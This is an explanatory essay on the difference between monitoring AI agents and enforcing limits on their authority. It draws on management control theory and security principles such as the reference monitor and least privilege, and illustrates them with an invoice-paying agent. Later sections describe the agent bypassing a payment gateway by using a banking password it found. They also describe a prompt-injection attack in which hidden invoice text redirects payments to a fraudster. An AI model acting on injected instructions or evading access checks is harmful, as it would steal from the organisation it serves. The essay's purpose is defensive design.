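# Why monitoring AI agents differs from controlling what they are permitted to do

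## What it means to watch an agent and what it means to limit it

An organisation can monitor its AI agents by recording and examining what they do. It can also control what they may do by setting limits on their actions and building barriers to enforce those limits. These are different activities, though writers on AI often use "oversight" or "control" for both. A company can watch an agent closely without being able to stop it, or confine it tightly with little idea of what it does inside the limits. Management scholars worked on the distinction long before AI agents existed. One of them, Robert Simons, sorted managers' means of control into four "levers".

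An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) contrasts it with a chatbot that drafts emails, because an agent acts on its decisions by calling other systems and changing their settings. A tool call is any action outside the model's own text, such as a database query, a file upload or an instruction to a bank. A trajectory is everything that happens in one task, including the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A log is a stored record of the whole trajectory or only a few chosen events.

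A credential is a password, key or digital token that another system checks before it accepts an instruction. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. For example, an agent in a sandbox might edit a copy of the company's accounts but have no network route to the real ones.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each emailed invoice, looks for the matching order and sends a payment instruction to the bank. The finance director has authorised it to pay up to £5,000 per invoice; staff handle anything larger. The software logs the payee, amount, time and invoice number of every payment. A payments manager can stop the agent by withdrawing its bank credential.

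The £5,000 figure is the agent's authority, meaning what the people responsible have entitled it to do. It is written in a policy document and known to the finance staff. The credential determines what the agent is able to do. If the bank has attached a £5,000 ceiling to the credential, an instruction to pay £8,000 fails regardless of the agent's reasoning, so the ceiling is an enforced limit. With an ordinary credential that has no ceiling, the £8,000 leaves the account. The payment log is a form of monitoring and cannot stop a payment by itself. The payments manager's power to withdraw the credential is a power of intervention.

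Any of these can change without the others changing. If the finance director cuts the limit to £2,000 by memo and nobody tells the bank, the agent can still pay a £3,000 invoice but no longer has the authority to. If the bank reissues the credential without its ceiling during a software upgrade, the agent becomes able to make larger payments, though its authority hasn't changed. The company might extend the log to cover the agent's reasoning and its searches of the supplier database, but this would not change what the agent can pay. If the log fails overnight, the payments continue. And if the payments manager goes on holiday without naming a deputy, the policy, ceiling and log are all still in place, but nobody can act on them until she returns.

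Even a complete payment log covers little of what an agent does. If the agent opened the payroll files while looking for an invoice, the log would not show it, because opening a file is not a payment.

### Where others have drawn the line

Company boards have the same trouble with vocabulary. In 2017, Cullen and Brennan's *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* reported 25 interviews and a focus group with directors of investment funds. These funds typically have no employees. The firm that launches a fund picks its directors and usually manages its investments through one of the firm's own divisions, so the directors are legally responsible for a business that other people run. None of them described their own role as control, and one disliked the word because "it suggests we have more power than we do".

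Earlier scholars had given Cullen and Brennan little to work with. Some used control, monitoring and oversight interchangeably. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in a much-cited paper of 1976, had counted budget restrictions and operating rules as "monitoring", and on that usage the bank's £5,000 ceiling would be monitoring too. Cullen and Brennan separated the terms by whether someone observes the conduct directly or at a distance, and whether that person can act on it:

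| | No action | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Monitoring | Control |
| Indirect observation | Oversight | Shareholder activism |

A clerk who reads the invoice agent's payment log and can do nothing about it is monitoring. The payments manager, who reads the same log and can withdraw the credential, has control. An outside director who sees a quarterly summary and can only take it up with the finance director has oversight, since any consequence has to come through somebody else. (Shareholders fill the remaining cell because they watch from afar but can still sell their holdings or vote.)

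These definitions are the researchers' reading of what a fairly small group of directors told them. The directors blurred monitoring and oversight, but did not blur either with control. The useful claim for agents is that monitoring can happen without leading to any control, or with consequences too minor to amount to control.

The other half of the claim, that monitoring must precede control, fits a manager who corrects staff but not the bank's ceiling, which blocks an £8,000 payment even when nobody is watching. Cullen and Brennan quote a broader definition from Edward Herman that does cover the ceiling. He defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Under this definition, someone can constrain an action in advance without observing it.

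Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, build on the boardroom study but separate control from oversight mainly by time. They describe control as acting before or during an action, through technical or operational means, to prevent a failure. Oversight mostly comes afterwards, to detect and remedy what went wrong, or consists of policy and governance. They class sandboxes, programmed limits and a human who approves actions as they arise as control, and logging and later review as oversight. The bank's ceiling is therefore control, and the payment log is an instrument of oversight. Manheim and Homewood judge that laws and official frameworks such as the EU AI Act rely on the word "oversight" without defining it clearly.

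Manheim and Homewood's argument bears most directly on monitoring when the oversight is meant to prevent harm. They write that preventive oversight "ultimately requires control". Anomaly detection software, for example, flags unusual events and alerts a person. If it flags that the invoice agent is about to pay the same supplier twice, the alert prevents nothing unless someone can hold the payment. Similarly, red-teamers attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, but a weakness remains until someone fixes or isolates it. A company that buys better detection software but gives the payments manager no way to suspend the agent will only learn of its losses sooner.

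Oversight after the fact is still useful. Banks often catch fraud in time to reverse the transaction, and when reversal is cheap and quick, catching an error late may work almost as well as blocking it. When the money can't be recovered, a log can only help the company avoid future losses.

Control requires someone to define the limit in advance or make a judgement in real time. Defining the limit is easy for a fuel injector, Manheim and Homewood's example of a machine too fast for human supervision, because its designers can specify every relevant condition. A £5,000 cap on payments is also easy to define. A rule that the agent may pay only genuine invoices is hard to define, and the cap alone would not stop a £4,900 payment to a fraudster.

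Monitoring and control are not always clearly distinct. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line on which a human inspector examines the finished goods and rejects the bad ones. If the line and the inspector are treated as separate, the inspector provides oversight by finding faults after the machine has made them, but if they are treated as a single system, the inspection is a control on what leaves the factory. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to management and insist that it has practical consequences. For the invoice agent, a fairly good test is whether the check happens before or after the money is sent. A checker who must release payments from a queue can prevent a loss, while one who reviews yesterday's payments can only find a loss that has already happened, even if she spots it quickly.

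### Sensing, deciding and intervening

Engineers describe control as a loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working control loop with three functions. Sensing takes readings from the environment, decision-making uses them to choose an action, and intervention carries it out. The next round of sensing then picks up what the action changed. For example, a heating system with a thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, and switches the heat on or off. Management textbooks describe the same structure in other terms, with a detector that measures, an assessor that compares the measurement with a standard, and an effector that alters behaviour.

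Monitoring provides information about what an agent does. A person who examines the payment log may notice that a payment broke the rules, but the log doesn't give them the authority to decide on a response or the technical means to carry it out, such as the power to withdraw a credential.

Each part of the loop can fail separately. Readings may be distorted, too coarse or too late. The decision-maker may freeze, or apply a rigid rule to a situation it does not fit. The intervention may come at the wrong moment or in the wrong place. Chin and colleagues add that a complete loop can still be too weak or too slow for its surroundings, like a thermostat that measures the room once a year. Timing matters a great deal with agents. If the invoice agent pays thirty invoices an hour and a clerk reads the log each morning after a twelve-hour night, the agent can have made 360 payments by then, worth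 up to £1.8 million and all within the £5,000 ceiling. A nightly cap on the total would limit that loss, whereas a more detailed log would do so only if somebody read it sooner and could act.

They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A boiler may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but the extra capacity doesn't help if someone has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, the payments manager's right to suspend the agent does little good if she would never use it in the last week of the quarter, when suppliers are pressing for payment.

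An enforced limit is unusual in this scheme because the company intervenes once, in advance, and the limit then works without further monitoring by staff. Chin and colleagues give a comparable example of a delivery company that sets constraints and incentives to shape its drivers' choices, rather than steering them minute by minute. The company still needs the loop, but at a slower pace. If suppliers raise their prices and half the invoices now exceed £5,000, someone has to notice, decide whether the limit still makes sense, and change it if it doesn't.

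### What firms report

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, which gives some idea of how firms combine monitoring with limits. Its sponsor, the security company Illumio, sells network segmentation, which divides a network so that a program in one part cannot freely reach the rest. Seventy per cent of respondents said their organisations now delegate to AI decisions that needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could fully see and audit every action an agent takes. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least a fifth of the organisations have delegated such decisions without being able to audit everything their agents do.

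Zorz reports that 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, which is a much looser standard than auditing every action. The invoice company could meet the looser standard by logging only payments.

The answers about limits are harder to interpret. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents put restricting an AI system's access ahead of trying to foresee each possible threat. But only 25% chose an explicit definition of what the agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. The other 75% may still have such limits, since respondents could pick only two controls. Illumio also has a commercial interest in concluding that firms restrict access too little, and all these figures are self-reported by firms.

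About a quarter of respondents said AI had accessed data it should not have, and about as many said an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. In such cases the technical barriers allowed something the organisation had not authorised. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president, says this happens because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. So organisations put off the restrictions until they understand the agent better and, he says, seldom get round to them.

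## How management control theory separates measuring from limiting

Firms that wait to understand an agent's work before restricting it face a problem that managers have long had with people. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) argues that managers can control work by watching how people do it, by measuring what they produce, or by relying on shared norms. The choice depends on how well managers understand the work and can measure its results.

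### Watching the work or measuring its results

Ouchi's main example was the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, with only 22 employees. The warehouse had about 1,400 employees, of whom about 150 were managers. Purchasing could stay small because the buyers got quotes from several manufacturers, and the competing prices gave them most of the information they needed. The warehouse had no market price for work such as packing a box well, so its foremen watched people work, asked them why they did things a certain way, and checked each person's output at the end of the day. The foremen had written rules to go by, but applying such rules takes a lot of effort because someone has to observe the work and compare it with the rule.

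Ouchi used the word "clan" for a group that relies on shared norms. A hospital, for example, can't easily measure what one nurse contributed to a patient's recovery, so it depends on a long training that teaches values as well as skills. He set out the options in a two-by-two table, to which one can add an agent task in each cell:

| | Steps well understood | Steps poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
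| **Results easy to measure** | Behaviour or output control. Ouchi's example: the Apollo moon programme. Agent task: paying invoices that match an order | Output control. Ouchi's example: a fashion boutique. Agent task: making a slow program run faster |
| **Results hard to measure** | Behaviour control. Ouchi's example: a tin-can factory. Agent task: screening new suppliers against a sanctions list | Clan control. Ouchi's example: a research laboratory. Agent task: proposing research projects |

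In the tin-can factory, managers know that if the workers and machines follow the right steps, the cans will be good even if nobody inspects them. Supplier screening is similar. Staff can write down which list to search and what to do about near matches, but a missed match may not be discovered for years, so they have to check that the steps were followed.

The boutique is the reverse case, because nobody can write rules that would make someone a good fashion buyer, but the owner can see each buyer's sales, profit margin and leftover stock. Similarly, programmers using an agent to speed up a slow program can compare running times and test results without knowing in advance which changes it will make.

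A research laboratory can use neither method, because the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades, so it chooses its scientists carefully and relies on the norms of their profession. A company whose agent proposes research projects would similarly have to rely on the agent's judgement.

The Apollo managers had a choice, because they could specify every step and could also see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi says that the cheaper method normally wins in such cases, but one failed flight would have cost so much that hundreds of controllers watched every step. The invoice agent has the same choice on a smaller scale. The company could check suppliers' statements at the end of the month, which is cheap, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone by then. (An invoice with no matching order moves the task into the right-hand column, since staff deal with those by a judgement they'd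 struggle to write down.)

### When to pay for information

Watching people costs money, and Ouchi's table doesn't show how much. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, added this cost from agency theory, the economics of delegated work. The "agent" in this theory is a person, such as an employee, who acts for a "principal", such as an employer. If the employer can see what the employee does, she can pay for the agreed behaviour. If she can't, the employee may slack. She can then buy information about his behaviour, through budgets, cost accounts or another layer of managers, or she can pay by results, which makes him bear losses that may not be his fault. A shop assistant on commission earns less in a recession however hard he works, and if he dislikes risk he will want extra pay for bearing it. So the employer compares the cost of watching with the cost of measuring results plus that extra pay.

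Eisenhardt tested the idea on 54 specialty shops in one Californian shopping centre. She treated a salary or hourly wage as behaviour control and commission as payment by results. Shops were much more likely to pay commission if their staff spent a lot of time advising customers, which is hard to break down into set steps. Shops with closer supervision were more likely to pay salaries. So were small chains, because commission is expensive for them to administer. The riskiness of the trade mattered least.

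A formula built from these factors classified 83% of the shops correctly, compared with 61% for guessing that every shop paid salaries. Eisenhardt fitted and checked it on the same shops, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. She also found that small chains made up for the lack of commission with closer supervision, which suggests that watching behaviour and measuring results can partly replace each other. Ouchi and Maguire (1975) had concluded in *Organizational Control* that the two can't replace each other, based on a study of employees at five levels of hierarchy.

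This calculation is much simpler for an AI agent because software needs no extra pay for bearing risk. Eisenhardt notes that if employees don't mind risk, the choice depends only on whether their behavior or their results are cheaper to measure. The invoice company can therefore compare the cost of reviewing the agent's steps with the cost of checking the accounts afterwards, including any losses it finds too late to recover.

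Both theories treat control mainly as measurement, and the careful selection of people as the alternative. Ouchi writes that to control an organisation, "we would have to monitor or measure something". But the purchasing supervisor in his example also told buyers never to accept a gift from a supplier. This rule limits what buyers may do, and Ouchi's table has no cell for it. Robert Simons gave such limits their own category.

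### Simons's four levers

Simons (1995) wrote *Control in an Age of Empowerment* for managers who wanted employees to use their initiative but worried about where it might lead. The investment bank Kidder, Peabody had just lost $350 million after one of its traders allegedly booked fictitious profits. In the article and in his book *Levers of Control*, published the same year, Simons argues that managers who treat control only as measuring progress against a plan are using only one of four levers of control.

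That familiar lever is **diagnostic control**. Managers set a target, measure the result from time to time and correct any deviation, so they don't have to watch all the time. For the invoice agent, the finance director might set targets of paying 98% of invoices within 30 days and making fewer than one duplicate payment in every thousand, and look more closely only if the monthly report shows that the agent missed either target.

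Diagnostic control fails when people under pressure manipulate the number being measured. The retailer Nordstrom paid more than $15 million to settle claims that supervisors had pressed sales staff to under-report their hours, which made sales per hour look better. Diagnostic control also fails to catch anything the targets leave out, so an agent that met both of the finance director's targets could still be opening the payroll files.

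A **beliefs system** states what the organisation values, which guides people where no rule applies. Senior managers at Johnson & Johnson met subordinates regularly to review the company's credo, and Simons credits the credo with guiding the company through the Tylenol crisis, when someone poisoned capsules of its best-known painkiller. The invoice agent's instructions might include the principle that the company pays its debts promptly and treats small suppliers fairly. This would help the agent respond sensibly to a genuine invoice with a typing error in the order number.

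If employees suspect that managers don't mean what the credo says, they become cynical and ignore it. With an agent, the greater worry is probably that it could misread the broad wording. It might decide, for example, that fairness means paying a struggling supplier before the goods arrive.

A **boundary system** tells people what they must not do. Simons thinks this is better than telling them what to do, because a detailed rule book discourages initiative, whereas a short list of prohibitions leaves people free to find their own way within those limits. Some boundaries are ethical. Large consulting firms forbid their staff to tell even a husband or wife who the clients are. Others are strategic. An international construction company kept a "turkey list" of projects it had learned to avoid, such as sewage plants.

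A boundary has force because crossing it is punished. Simons mentions the familiar story of a manager who is fired for padding an expense claim by $50, a harsh penalty that serves mainly to warn everyone else. For the invoice agent, the £5,000 limit in the policy document is a boundary, and a rule never to change a supplier's bank details would be another.

Companies often write their boundaries too late. General Electric adopted several of its codes of conduct only after a crisis. Boundaries can also be too tight, as Mike Bourne of Cranfield University points out in a guide for accountants. He gives the example of Ross Perot, an IBM salesman whose plan to run other companies' computer facilities didn't fit IBM's idea of its business. Perot left and built a very successful company on the plan. The invoice company might make a similar but smaller mistake if it banned every payment without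 an order number, which could stop the agent from paying the electricity bill.

Under **interactive control**, senior managers involve themselves regularly in their subordinates' decisions to learn what has changed. When PepsiCo received new market-share figures each week, 60 or 70 people would start work on them at once because they knew senior managers would ask about them. Managers used the figures less to test performance than to prompt debate about what was happening and what to do. The payments manager could use the agent's log this way if she met the company's buyers every week and asked, for instance, why so many suppliers had suddenly changed their bank details.

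Such meetings take up a lot of managers' time, and the construction company Simons described ran only one of its systems interactively. The meetings also depend on people willing to bring bad news. Simons (1999) warned in *How Risky Is Your Company?* that the confident culture of a successful company can silence these people.

### Where monitoring and authority fit

Monitoring can serve either diagnostic or interactive control, depending on how managers use the information. Simons developed this distinction in *Strategic Orientation and Top Management Attention to Control Systems* (1991), a study of 30 American businesses that made health care products. His 1995 article shows two companies using profit plans differently. One, a construction company, set its plans annually and then looked only at exceptions. At Johnson & Johnson, managers repeatedly re-estimated their plans and debated what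 had changed since the last forecast.

The invoice agent's log can likewise serve either kind of control, provided someone reads it. It serves diagnostic control if the finance director compares it with a target each month, and interactive control if the payments manager takes it to a meeting about unexplained patterns.

Setting an agent's authority draws on boundary systems and on internal controls, which Simons keeps separate from the four levers. Internal controls are the routine safeguards that protect a company's assets and keep its records accurate. In his article, Simons mentions two such safeguards, independent oversight and separation of duties, and complains that companies often gave them up when cutting middle managers. According to Morris's review of *Levers of Control*, a checklist in the book puts internal controls alongside the four levers because every lever depends on reliable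 data. Martin, in *Simons' Levers of Control in Relation to the Balanced Scorecard*, lists internal controls as a fifth lever.

The accountancy body ACCA gives everyday examples. A junior manager may book flights up to $500 but needs a senior colleague's approval for anything more expensive. In a post room that receives cash, one employee opens the envelopes and another records the money. ACCA also includes physical restraints, such as fixing equipment in place so that nobody can take it. Access limits similarly protect data and bank accounts.

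The bank's £5,000 ceiling is an internal control in this sense, whereas the finance director's memo about the same figure is a boundary. A technical setting that stops the payment credential from adding new suppliers is also an internal control, because a fraudster who misled the agent would still have to get a false supplier past someone else.

A company needs more monitoring to enforce a boundary than an internal control. Punishment works only if someone notices the offence, so a company that relies on the $50 rule has to check expense claims. The ceiling needs no such check. But monitoring also depends on internal controls, because the monthly report and the weekly meeting are of little use if the agent can edit its own payment log.

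### What changes when the worker is an AI agent

These theories were all developed for people, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical study, warns that they apply only imperfectly to AI agents. Management theory deals with subordinates whose understanding a manager can check by talking to them, and agency theory deals with self-interested parties to a contract. An AI agent need not have interests that conflict with the company's. Problems are more likely to come from misalignment or drift, in which the agent acquires dispositions that differ from what the company wants.

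Simons's boundaries are the clearest case because they rely on the fear of punishment. The employee who hears about the padded expense claim has a salary and a reputation to protect, so he takes more care with his own claims. The invoice agent has no salary or reputation to protect. Shutting it down after an £8,000 payment prevents it from making more payments but doesn't deter other agents. The company can rewrite their instructions or have the model retrained, but this changes their behaviour directly rather than through fear. A written prohibition may still work, since agents often follow instructions, but it can't rely on the fear of punishment.

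A company has far more power over an agent's surroundings than over an employee's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes deployments in which one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the computing environment they run in. An employee who is forbidden to talk to a competitor can still phone one, but a company can run an agent on a system with no outside connection. Technical barriers can therefore largely replace the punishments used to enforce rules on people, as long as someone can express the rules in technical terms.

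Close monitoring also causes problems with people that largely disappear with agents. Ouchi thought it offends people's sense of autonomy, so they do only what they must and end up needing even more supervision. He recommended it only where nothing gentler would work. A company can record every step an agent takes without worrying about morale or resignations.

It is harder to know what to look for in those records. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) point out in *The CASE Framework* that ordinary automation follows a fixed sequence, so tests before release show how it will behave afterwards. An agent chooses its own steps and may do things its designers never specified.

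This weakens the reasoning behind the tin-can factory. The staff may understand supplier screening and write good instructions, and the agent may still do something else when it runs into difficulty. If it couldn't open the official sanctions list, for instance, it might search the web and use an out-of-date copy. So managers need to know both how the task should be done and how the agent will do it.

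Copying a model weakens the separation of duties. When one employee prepares a payment and another approves it, a thief has to deceive or recruit both. If two copies of the same model do these jobs, a forged invoice that fools one may well fool the other. Telukunta and colleagues say that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, even when nominally independent. Separate credentials would still help, because an attacker who took over one copy would get only half the powers needed. But a human approver, or a simple program that compares the invoice with the order, would protect the company better.

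Speed is hardest on interactive control, which relies on people talking to each other. Telukunta and colleagues analyse the problem with the Law of Requisite Variety, a principle from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. It holds that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its possible responses are as varied as the disturbances it has to deal with. They turn this into a condition for human oversight:

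human variety × gain from tools ≥ agent variety at its peak

Human variety is the range of situations that the overseers can handle unaided, and the gain is how far their tools extend it. If the invoice agent meets hundreds of different kinds of irregularity in a night, two clerks can't deal with them all. Software that groups similar cases and passes on only the unusual ones would raise the left side of the inequality. On this view, the company could also make monitoring easier by restricting the agent to known suppliers and fixed amounts, which would lower the right side and leave less for the clerks to understand.

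### Trouble with the categories

Accounting researchers have used Simons's levers widely but inconsistently. Tessier and Otley (2012), in *A Conceptual Development of Simons' Levers of Control Framework*, examined earlier studies and found ambiguities in how those studies defined the levers. They argue that loose concepts lead to mixed results and make it hard for researchers to build on each other's work. Curtis, Lillis and Sweeney (2017), in *Simons' Levers of Control Framework*, still found the definitions unstable. Some studies restricted the levers to formal routines based on information, and others didn't. Knowles (2023), in *Enhancement of Simons Levers of Control framework*, notes that Simons's original version left out informal controls, such as the habits and expectations of colleagues.

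The £5,000 limit shows how the confusion arises. It is a boundary in the memo and an internal control at the bank. If the finance director counts how many invoices exceed it each month and compares the number with a target, she is using it diagnostically. If the weekly meeting discusses whether rising prices have made it too low, the company is also using it interactively. Two researchers could easily classify the limit differently, and both would have good reasons.

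Tessier and Otley separate what a control deals with from how managers use it. They distinguish performance systems from boundary systems, each at a strategic and an operational level. Managers can use any of these diagnostically or interactively, and can attach rewards or punishments to them. Their scheme comes closer than Simons's to the difference between measuring and limiting. It also allows for a company that uses a limit as a source of information, for example by tracking how often the agent hits it.

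Tessier and Otley also distinguish what managers intend by a control from how employees perceive it. A similar distinction could matter for agents, which may interpret an instruction differently from the person who wrote it.

Curtis and colleagues would instead tie each definition to the core ideas in Simons's writings and explicitly include informal controls in the framework.

For AI agents, the levers are more useful for describing what a control does in a particular company than for counting controls. If researchers asked firms whether they have "boundary controls" on their agents, a firm with a memo and a firm with a payment limit set at its bank could both answer yes, but only the bank limit would stop an £8,000 payment.

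### Existing applications to AI

Sentinella, Schnegg and Möller (2023), in *A Management Control oriented Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, applied all four levers to companies' use of AI. They compared existing governance frameworks and interviewed ten people at four large Swiss companies in telecommunications, transport and finance. In their scheme, often called the St. Gallen framework, the beliefs system explains why the company uses AI. One of the financial firms held that AI should support its staff rather than replace them. The boundary system matches restrictions to levels of risk. The same firm let software process text automatically but kept people in charge of prices for business customers. Performance indicators and audits provide diagnostic control, while workshops and oversight committees provide interactive control.

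The interviews suggest that the companies were better at declaring such systems than at running them. All four wanted to audit their AI for problems such as unintended bias after deployment, but only the telecommunications company had a technical tool for this, which it had built itself. Few employees attended the transport company's workshops on its AI. At one financial firm, two interviewees contradicted each other about whether it used fully automated decisions. The framework is also loose in the way critics complain of, since it lists regular audits under both diagnostic and interactive control.

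Sentinella and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and leave later research to confirm whether the levers have the expected effects. They did the interviews in 2019, before companies had today's kind of agents, and most of the controls they describe guide the people who build and use AI. How well the levers would work on an agent that acts for itself remains an open question.

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) deal with agents directly. They start from information systems research that, much like Ouchi, divides control into behaviour, outcome, clan and self-control. That research assumes a company's rules sit in systems with owners and records. With agents, rules can move into informal instructions. A clerk might tell the invoice agent to treat one supplier's bills as urgent, and a year later nobody remembers who added the instruction or knows whether it fits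 the payment policy. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated burden of finding, testing and reconciling such instructions "rule debt". They propose seven propositions and illustrate them with cases from fields such as law, auditing and procurement, but don't test them.

*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing AI in large companies, comes close to separating limits from monitoring. One part covers what agents can do, with lists of permitted tools, transaction limits, approval points and ways to interrupt or reverse an action. Another covers monitoring their behavior. The two overlap somewhat, because the part on limits also includes audit trails. But an engineer who followed the architecture would still have to provide for both, and could not substitute a dashboard for a transaction limit.

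Telukunta and colleagues have gone furthest in looking for evidence. Their framework applies engineering control theory to single agents, complex systems theory to groups of agents, cybernetics to human supervision, and reliability engineering to large fleets. They coded public reports of agent failures, software tools and company deployments by these four layers. By their count, 82% of the documented failures involved more than one layer, and all 35 of the deployments they scored fell into the lowest maturity band. These figures depend on their own categories and scoring scale, and on which failures became public. None of the three studies compares companies that follow the framework with companies that don't, so they can't show that it prevents failures.

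## The case for limiting authority first

People who build and run AI agents disagree about whether limits or monitoring should come first. Security engineers usually start with limits. If the invoice agent cannot pay more than £5,000, nobody has to notice an £8,000 payment, work out why the agent made it, or try to get the money back. The limit also works the same way whether the agent misread an invoice, fell for a fraudster's trick or acquired aims of its own.

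The company can set limits without foreseeing every way the agent might go wrong, because it only has to know which outcomes it can't accept.

### The reference monitor

The reasoning goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to share the same computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel on the problem. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against what the panel called a malicious user, who had legitimate access and could run any program he liked. An AI agent with a company login and the ability to write its own commands is in much the same position, even if its intentions are good.

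The panel recommended a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks a list of what the program's user is allowed to do and refuses anything the list doesn't permit. Despite its name, it is therefore an enforced limit and not a form of monitoring. Anderson draws the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side and the things they might use across the top. In the invoice company's grid, the agent's row might have "read" under the orders database, "create, up to £5,000" under payments, and nothing under payroll.

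Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs every time, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off, so the check did not run every time. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. It also couldn't protect itself, since several teams had already broken into it.

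The panel doubted that such break-in exercises could show that a system was safe. If a team fails to get in, that shows only that this team found no flaw.

Because of the third requirement, many engineers don't want an AI model to do the checking. A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can test its response to every possible input. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument in an October 2026 essay, which Brown (2026) quotes at length in *The Insider Problem*. Nadella wants the controls on what a model can reach to be outside the model, because otherwise a company may end up with one opaque model "watched by another opaque model". Brown agrees, but notes that Microsoft sells products for this purpose.

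### Least privilege and safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned this thinking into design principles that engineers still use. Two of them, complete mediation and economy of mechanism, closely match Anderson's second and third requirements. Another, least privilege, gives each program or user only the access its job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or attack.

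Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, access should depend on a permission, not merely on the absence of a prohibition, because omissions from a list of permissions are easier to notice. If the invoice company forgets to include a supplier on its approved list, the supplier will complain and someone will correct the list. If it keeps a list of known fraudsters instead, the next fraudster won't be on it, and nobody will report the omission.

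Saltzer and Schroeder also considered reliably recording breaches instead of preventing them. They thought this rarely suited computers, because a clever intruder could undo the damage to the system's records and erase the record of his tampering. An agent that can edit its own log poses the same risk.

Microsoft has applied least privilege to its own agents. Its *Beware of double agents* (2025) says that an agent's access must not exceed its role and that the company bars any agent it can't monitor. In October 2026 Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice-president whom Brown quotes, went further. He thinks an agent should "begin with no authority" and receive only the access its approved task needs, for as long as the task lasts, rather than automatically inherit the access of the person it works for.

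### How a permission check works

Suppose the invoice agent needs to pay a paper supplier £3,200. In a well-designed system, a small program called a payment gateway holds the bank credential, and the agent doesn't. The agent sends the gateway a payment request and an access token that the company issued for this batch of invoices.

| Step | What the gateway does | What would make it refuse |
|---|---|---|
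| Identity | Confirms that the request comes from the invoice agent, using a key that no other program or person holds | Another program sends the request |
| Credential | Checks that the access token is genuine and still valid | The token has expired, or the payments manager has withdrawn it |
| Scope | Reads what the token allows, which is payments of up to £5,000 to existing suppliers | The agent asks to pay £8,000 or to add a new supplier |
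| Policy decision | Compares the details with the company's rules | No order matches the invoice, or the account number differs from the one on file |
| Enforcement | Sends the payment instruction to the bank | The request failed any earlier step, so nothing goes to the bank |

The gateway checks a few fixed fields against a few fixed rules, so it would never read a persuasive paragraph from the agent about why the paper supplier needs £8,000 today.

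This works only if the agent has no other route to the bank. If a clerk saved the finance team's online banking password in a shared folder, the agent could find it, log in to the bank's website and pay the £8,000 there. The gateway would still work as designed, but it would no longer meet Anderson's requirement that the check run every time.

### Why "do not" in a prompt enforces nothing

A company could skip the gateway and add a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "Do not pay more than £5,000." But the model processes that sentence along with the invoice, the supplier's emails and everything else in the task. If the model then generates a tool call for a larger payment, the bank will carry it out unless the credential has a payment limit.

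The sentence fails all three of Anderson's requirements. It isn't tamper-proof, because text that the model reads later can change its effect. No separate step compares each payment with it, so nothing ensures that every payment is checked. And nobody can test the model on every combination of text it might receive.

Such instructions are still worth writing, since some rules, like being polite to suppliers, have no good technical equivalent. Instructions also make enforced limits less of a nuisance, because an agent told about the £5,000 ceiling can pass a larger invoice to staff straight away instead of trying to pay it and failing.

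### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A program's request can pass a permission check even when the program is acting for someone who lacks that permission. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened with a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial computer service. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept its usage statistics, which also held the service's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

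Hardy explained that the compiler worked for two parties and could not indicate whose authority it was using at any moment. His solution was the "capability", which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. A user would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for the billing file could not send output there.

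An AI agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A fraudster might send an invoice with white text on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The fraudster has no access to the company's bank account, but the agent does. Agents are also easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. The compiler kept file names separate from its own instructions, whereas a language model receives the company's instructions and the fraudster's as one stream of text.

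Some designs try to restore the separation between instructions and data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program setting out the steps. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the values the program needs, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

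If the invoice agent worked this way, the first model might write a program that reads the invoice, finds the matching order and pays the supplier. The hidden line could not add another step, because the program would be written before anything opened the invoice. It could still corrupt a value, since the second model might extract the fraudster's account number. To prevent this, the company would need a policy requiring account numbers to come from its own supplier database. The software would have a record that this number came from an email and would refuse the payment.

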